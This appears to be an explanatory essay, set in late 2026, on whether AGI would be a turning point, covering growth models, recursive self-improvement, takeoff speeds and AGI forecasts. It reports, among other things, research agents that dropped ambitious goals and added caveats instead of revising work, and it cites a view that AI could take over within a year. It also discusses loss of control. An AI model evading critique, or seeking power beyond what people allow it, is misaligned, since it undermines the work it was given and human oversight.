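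Three growth modes have only two transitions between them, which is very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. His model also implied that the industrial economy was still speeding up towards a doubling time of about six years, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

The early data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. DeLong's series combines population estimates with crude guesses about output per person. One contributor to the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity* had built an elaborate model of the record, but doubted that anyone could learn much more from "fancy math" than from a verbal argument. The record does show that the growth rate has risen enormously at least once, so another rise is possible, but it can't show that AI would cause one.

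In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids arguments about which tasks count as intelligence, and a narrow system could meet it if its effects were large enough. But it makes "transformative AI will be a turning point" true by definition, so the question is whether AGI would be transformative.

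### The Technological Richter Scale

The statistician Nate Silver created the Technological Richter Scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would rate on it in 2040.

| Level | Description | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
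| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The remaining 30% of the experts' probability went to level 7, "technology of the decade", or below. Credit cards are at level 7.

Electricity changed daily life everywhere, but income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the 1870s, with no lasting jump after factories and homes were wired. A technology at level 8 can therefore leave the growth rate roughly unchanged. Levels 9 and 10 fit the turning-point claim much better, and the experts gave those two levels a combined 35%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the panel's earlier combined figure as 32%.

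Among people who answered in both years, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The question was about AI in 2040, whether or not AGI exists by then, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 could give a low rating and still think AGI would transform the world.

### The intelligence explosion

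The main argument that AGI would be a turning point is based on Good's feedback loop, which he said would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine able to start it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, makes the argument in its current form. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks companies might soon build a system able to develop its own successor. That would start a process of recursive self-improvement that would "utterly transform the economy". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

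1. AI can do the work of AI researchers.
2. More research effort produces better AI.
3. Better AI adds research effort faster than further progress gets harder.
4. The gains spread through the economy.

Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues tested the first premise in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave AI agents the main question from each of two AI papers that were not yet published. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and web access. The papers' original researchers then graded the results.

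The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the graders but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

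Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The study's leaders are also well-known sceptics of rapid self-improvement, as they acknowledge. According to R&D World, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a further run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and both models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

The result still suggests a useful distinction between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but not whether a research question is worth six months of work. AI has improved fastest where success is easy to check. That includes much of AI research, such as making models run faster, and AI already speeds up coding inside AI companies. The first premise is therefore partly true today. It is still unclear how much of the remaining research an AI would have to do before progress sped up dramatically.

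### Chips, experiments and diminishing returns

The second premise runs into a shortage of computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Imagine a project that takes 100 days, 60 for thinking and coding and 40 for training runs. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times faster, the project still takes 40.6 days, so it goes only about 2.5 times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

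1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is 95% instead of 60%, the same hundredfold gain makes the project almost 17 times as fast. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is about the value of p.

An AI system doing AI research might also need fewer experiments if it chose them better, and it might run more of them on the same chips by using smaller models or making training more efficient. But small experiments can mislead, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor add that extra effort can be wasted if everyone pursues the same ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for example, before these became the basis of nearly all modern AI.

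Diminishing returns threaten the third premise. The easiest discoveries usually come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Let r be the number of times AI's quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Assume also that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that AI twice as good does twice as much research per month. If the first doubling of quality takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

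| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | Progress slows |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | Blow-up after about 41 months |

This is the earlier growth equation with b = 1 − 1/r, so b is positive and the loop runs away when r is above 1, but b is negative and the loop fizzles out when r is below 1.

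Diminishing returns alone do not refute the argument. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. But research effort had doubled only about four times while density doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of density, which implies an r of about 5 for chips. A feedback loop through chips would still be slow because companies have to build factories. Software can change overnight, but estimates of its r fall on both sides of 1 and have wide margins of error.

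Even with r above 1, the loop would eventually end. Algorithms cannot become infinitely efficient, so r must fall at some point, and AI's progress would still follow an S-curve. A loop that stopped after three doublings might look like several years of research, while one that ran for twenty would make AI about a million times better by the same measure.

### Takeoff speeds

The values of p and r largely determine how fast a takeoff would be. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled the process in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His median estimate was about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Both thresholds include tasks that AI could automate even if companies were not yet using it for them.

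In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in world output.

A fast takeoff also need not involve a sudden break. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the role of AI in AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees, but notes that a continuous curve can still rise extremely fast. It compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away.

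### From better AI to faster growth

To also cause explosive economic growth, AI has to do much more than improve itself. Davidson's earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He found that standard growth models can produce such rates if AI replaces human labour across the economy.

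A textbook equation for output shows why:

Y = A·K<sup>0.3</sup>·L<sup>0.7</sup>

Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is technology. If a country doubles its capital, output rises by only about 23%, because it has no extra people to use the new machines. Doubling labour as well would double output, but companies can't produce more people. If AI can do people's work, however, companies can use their profits to buy more labour in the form of chips, and so double both K and L. The extra AI workers can also do research, which raises A, so output more than doubles. This would restore the old loop between people and ideas, with chips in place of children, and b would be positive again.

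Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed this argument and nine objections to it, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could substitute broadly for human labour, but that high confidence was not warranted. Erdil has also argued that AI this capable is probably decades away, so a person can accept the growth argument and still reject short timelines.

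The phrase "substitute broadly" matters because the work AI can't do would limit growth. Suppose AI makes 80% of the economy's work almost free, but the other 20%, such as nursing and building, takes as many people as before. If customers want the two in fixed proportions, output can rise at most fivefold, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 17% a year, which would feel like a revolution. Over forty years, it adds about 4 percentage points a year. In either case, the extra growth stops once AI has taken over the 80%, so a lasting jump requires AI to keep taking over more of the remaining work. Robots would help, but people may still want human nurses even when robot nurses are available.

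A change in who holds power would not require this fourth premise. If the first three held for one AI company, it could have a system much better than anyone else's at hacking or military planning while most shops and hospitals still used older software.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known critics of the idea that AGI would mark a break in history. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI's economic and social effects would take decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should control, and expect it to spread through society roughly as earlier technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

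They treat inventing a technology, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better AI model directly affects only the first. In a later account, Narayanan divides the last stage into early adoption and adaptation, when organisations reorganise around the technology. He expects adaptation to be the slowest stage and thinks it has barely begun.

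Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. In steam-powered factories, one big engine drove every machine through belts and shafts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line, along with changes in training, hiring and labour laws. That took about 40 years. Narayanan expects companies that treat AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers to be similarly disappointed.

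He sees early signs of this in software. Writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it through testing, maintenance and work with customers. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast. He also reports that over about two years, AI agents' accuracy on benchmarks rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. An agent that gets 70% of tasks right is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70%, because its owner can give it only those tasks. If it fails unpredictably on 30% of tasks, somebody has to check all its work.

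*AGI is not a milestone*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, applies the framework to the turning-point claim and contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and within weeks it had helped to end a war. With AGI, people would disagree about whether anyone had built it, and its effects would depend on years of work by companies, schools and regulators. An announcement would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that cheap intelligence would be enough for faster growth. They argue that steam power alone did not cause the industrial revolution, since the Romans had it and did not industrialize.

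They distinguish capability from power when discussing the danger of losing control. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is its ability to change the world, which depends on what people let it do. A very capable system with no access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons has little power. So there is not necessarily a level of capability at which people automatically lose control. They expect businesses to avoid deploying AI without oversight, and want regulation to give businesses more reason to avoid it.

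This is probably the weakest part of their case, because a company can gain a lot by giving its AI more freedom than its competitors give theirs. Their economic argument is stronger. A finance ministry, for example, can't use AI to run its payments until someone has connected the systems, rewritten the rules and decided who is liable for mistakes.

### The replies

The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals that buy certified software, and argued that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cited one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many had not waited for their employers to approve a system. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that many people can use AI without using it much.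 By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The project answered that hours are a poor measure, since one short conversation could decide a country's tariff policy.

Its more important reply is that only AI companies, governments and armed forces need to adopt AI quickly. AI companies know the technology better than anyone and face little regulation when they use it for their own research. If they reached superintelligence, they could use it to remove obstacles elsewhere. This reply works only if the earlier premises hold. It is also a stronger argument for a change in who holds power than for a rapid change in the whole economy.

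The two sides also disagree about how AI learns. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations, which takes time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked whether better models might instead transfer what they had learned from subjects where data is plentiful. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that driving doesn't inherently require decades of data, because a teenager can learn it in a few months, even though self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would remove much of the delay, but it would still have to wait for results in fields such as medicine, where a trial has to follow patients for years.

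In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a mostly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if someone built and deployed such systems within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. They disagreed about whether that was likely. Narayanan and Kapoor thought strong AGI couldn't be developed in a laboratory, because building it would require long experience in the real world. The other authors thought it more likely than not within ten years.

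The essay predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Mathematical results from November 2026 already cast doubt on that prediction, although Claude worked on the Riemann proof with a mathematician, not independently. The essay also allowed that AI agents might be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029, which is compatible with AI advancing mathematics.

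### The normal-technology view in late 2026

Narayanan restated his position in a July 2026 conference keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*. He called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and said his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but he considers self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence to be four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. For example, an AI that made its successor run twice as fast would have improved itself without becoming more creative.

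He even agrees that AGI is already here in the sense that today's models could eventually transform the economy without improving, because most of the remaining obstacles lie outside the models. He argues that even a superintelligence could not get past the limits on some problems, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead. He also expects people who use AI to stay ahead of AI acting alone, if they choose to keep control.

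On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will study both self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's effects. They now criticise people who point to an obstacle and stop there. If clinical trials would delay new drugs, they want to know whether regulators can speed up trials without making them less safe. Policy therefore partly determines how long the delay lasts, so the forty years it took to electrify factories is not a fixed timetable for AI.

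Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, suggests that anyone predicting such a change should name the milestone they expect to trigger it, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as people. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments watch for AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research, at which point planners should revisit any assumption that the change is far away.

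Narayanan's comparison with the industrial revolution also narrows the dispute. That revolution is the clearest turning point in the economic record, yet it took generations, and annual growth averaged below 3% during it. A change on that scale would satisfy Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI even if it took until the 2060s. But it would have no date that anyone could forecast, just as the industrial revolution did not begin on the day James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769.

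## The forecasts cited in support

Each forecast cited for the turning-point claim gives a date for something narrower than the claim itself, such as a panel agreeing that AGI exists, a system passing four tests, or an AI company no longer needing human programmers. The central dates range from 2027 to 2050, and much of that spread arises because the forecasts are about different events.

### A panel of experts

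The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under its definition, AGI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as they do.

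The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, but the experts gave a 20% chance that it won't. With that chance included, their forecasts imply about a 20% probability of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because each figure it uses is the median answer to a separate question and may come from a different person.

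The forecast event also requires half the panel to agree that a system meets the definition, which could happen years after the system first exists, especially since falling short in a single occupation would disqualify it. The panel answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a new survey might well produce earlier dates.

### Two questions on Metaculus

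Metaculus, the platform that runs the forecasting cup, also combines predictions from its users on when AGI will arrive. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions that a single system must meet:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to.
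- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms of the first level in under 100 hours of play.

A second question, about "general" AI, sets harder conditions. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, do well on exam questions in dozens of subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

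The table compares the median answers on Metaculus in October 2026 with those of a year earlier.

| Question | October 2025 | October 2026 | Middle half of the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 32.8 | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 |

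The date for general AI moved more than two and a half years closer, while the date for weakly general AI moved six weeks. The early end of the weakly general range had already passed when Metaculus showed these figures in late October, so its users gave roughly a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed. Such a system could exist without being recognized, because someone has to test it and announce the result, and AI companies have little reason to test their best models on the required video game, which dates from 1984.

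*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the definition of general AI too strict in one way and too lenient in another. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other AI, but not long projects or new scientific ideas. A company could automate most office work and still not meet the definition because its robot could not assemble the model car. A system that passed all four tests might also be unable to hold down a job.

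The medians are also inconsistent. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI. This is partly because different people answered the questions, about 1,900 for general AI and only 357 for the gap, and because medians of separate questions need not add up. Many users also seem to think a system could be superintelligent without being able to build model cars.

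The median forecast from 35 Metaculus users for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, with a middle range of 3.4% to 11.6%. At the median rate, output would double in about ten years. That would be faster than any sustained global growth on record, but far below the 30% a year that economists use as a threshold for explosive growth. A forecast from so few people is weak evidence, but it shows that someone can expect AGI in 2030 without expecting explosive growth.

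### Predictions by company leaders

The heads of AI companies tend to give earlier dates than the expert panel, usually without a probability. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026 uses a demanding definition. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system that could do every office job might still fail that test.

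Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. It restates the prediction precisely enough to be proved wrong, then explains why it probably won't come true.

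In October 2025, TechCrunch reported Altman as saying that OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, a narrower milestone than AGI. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's prediction as a miss, along with Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

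The State of AI Report 2026, an annual review of the field, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can score the prediction. Brockman, who thinks AGI is already here, could call it correct today, while Marcus could call it wrong at the end of 2027 if the best model still misread charts.

Company leaders have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. 80,000 Hours expects progress to be slower than they predict, though perhaps by only a few years.

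### METR's time horizon

Many of the shortest timelines use METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

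P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. It does not mean that agents can do a day of an employee's work, because METR's contractors start with no background, like a new hire, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. The tasks are also well defined, with results that a computer can check.

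The 50% figure also averages over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | When METR published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
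| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

METR's original paper in March 2025 found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of one working week would grow to one working year (about 50 weeks) in 20 months, compared with more than three years at the old pace.

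Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, which is about the length of Astra's working week. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from May, it would have passed 8 hours in October 2026.

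### How far to trust the horizons

METR has had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. Most tasks in the original set took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the best models could complete nearly all of even the larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January. Because the models failed so few long tasks, the estimates became very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

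Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which may explain part of the jump from Opus 4.6 to Astra.

Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore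 much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to what METR assumes, so the finding does not undermine the recent growth.

The choice of tasks affects the measured time horizon more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on a random selection of an AI company's own work. A model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks might have a horizon of 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and 3 to 5 hours on the company's work.

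The November update also tested judgement directly. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone using time horizons to predict AGI has to estimate how quickly progress on checkable work will carry over to work that requires judgement, because the trend line does not measure this.

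### From time horizons to coding speed

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed model of AI timelines and revises its forecasts every few months. The model's first milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

At first, the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the length it thought such a system would need. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

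On a simple exponential, even the lower requirement, a working year of about 2,000 hours, would not be met until late 2029. The longest 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours, so reaching 2,000 hours would take 10.4 doublings, and Kokotajlo estimates four months for each. His median of mid-2028 depended on the doublings getting faster, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether they will. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the AI Futures Project conceded in August that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

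It therefore added a method that uses the speed-up AI gives to programmers. A speed-up of 1x means no help at all, so the method tracks the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If the speed-up today is u, the doubling time is d and the speed-up at the Automated Coder threshold is U, then the wait is

T = d × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's inputs in August 2026 were a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. The speed-up minus 1 is the quantity that doubles, and it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

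| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 4.2 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Threshold of 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

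The threshold is the input nobody can measure yet, but raising it from 20x to 32x, the value in the project's full model, adds only about four months to the wait. This low sensitivity to the threshold is the method's main advantage over time horizons. The doubling time has a much larger effect because the whole wait is proportional to it.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, although the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen those from the simple speed-up method.

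The authors then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland added time for unknown mistakes, partly because an earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he now thinks his own guess of 2030 looks closer. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so if a law or an agreement slowed companies down, the delay would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

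### How much AI speeds up the work today

The inputs look precise, but estimates of the present speed-up ranged from almost nothing to fourfold:

- A METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.
- Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour in AI research. The figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.
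- Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026.

With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, 1.04x puts the Automated Coder in April 2030 and 4x puts it in September 2027. He chose 2x as a compromise.

The doubling time also came mainly from Anthropic's surveys. The median answer rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x seven months later. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, which staff were using by April, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

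If respondents exaggerated to the same degree in both surveys, the doubling time would not change much. But some of the apparent growth could come from differences between the surveys. The first covered a group of especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean.

METR added a different kind of evidence in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which followed eleven weeks of interviews and work with internal data. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the assessment, reports that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on an internal index of many benchmarks, up from about 15 before. That is about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra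 speed by October 2026.

Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7x. Greenblatt's figure is the same, but it estimates how much more researchers get done. METR's figure is for the progress of the models, which also depends on experiments and computing power, so it implies a much larger effect from AI. For example, if coding takes up half of the time in a research project and AI speeds up nothing else, AI would have to make coding about 5.7 times as fast for the whole project to go 1.7 times as fast.

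There are good reasons for caution. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR called the 80% a guess. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this. Most of the benchmarks test tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest.

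### The November forecasts

METR's report produced the newest and most dramatic forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, an AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

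They reached similar dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
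| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

These six methods are less independent than they appear, because several use data from Anthropic. The last one also treats METR's estimate as correct. In August, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's figure is too high. To illustrate with invented numbers, if METR had a 50% chance of reporting such a speed-up when it was real and a 5% chance when it was not, its report should raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to about 29%.

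Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong but could not say why. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also have evidence about research taste that conflicts with METR's judgement tests. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing between research directions. But those tasks had verifiable answers, while METR's staff were judging whether the models' ideas were useful.

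Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he also thinks many recent revisions should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their work was moving. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, who defined "slow takeoff", thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

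### Why skilled forecasters differ by decades

The forecasts with a date, or a probability for one, compare as follows.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same survey, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus (October 2026) | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
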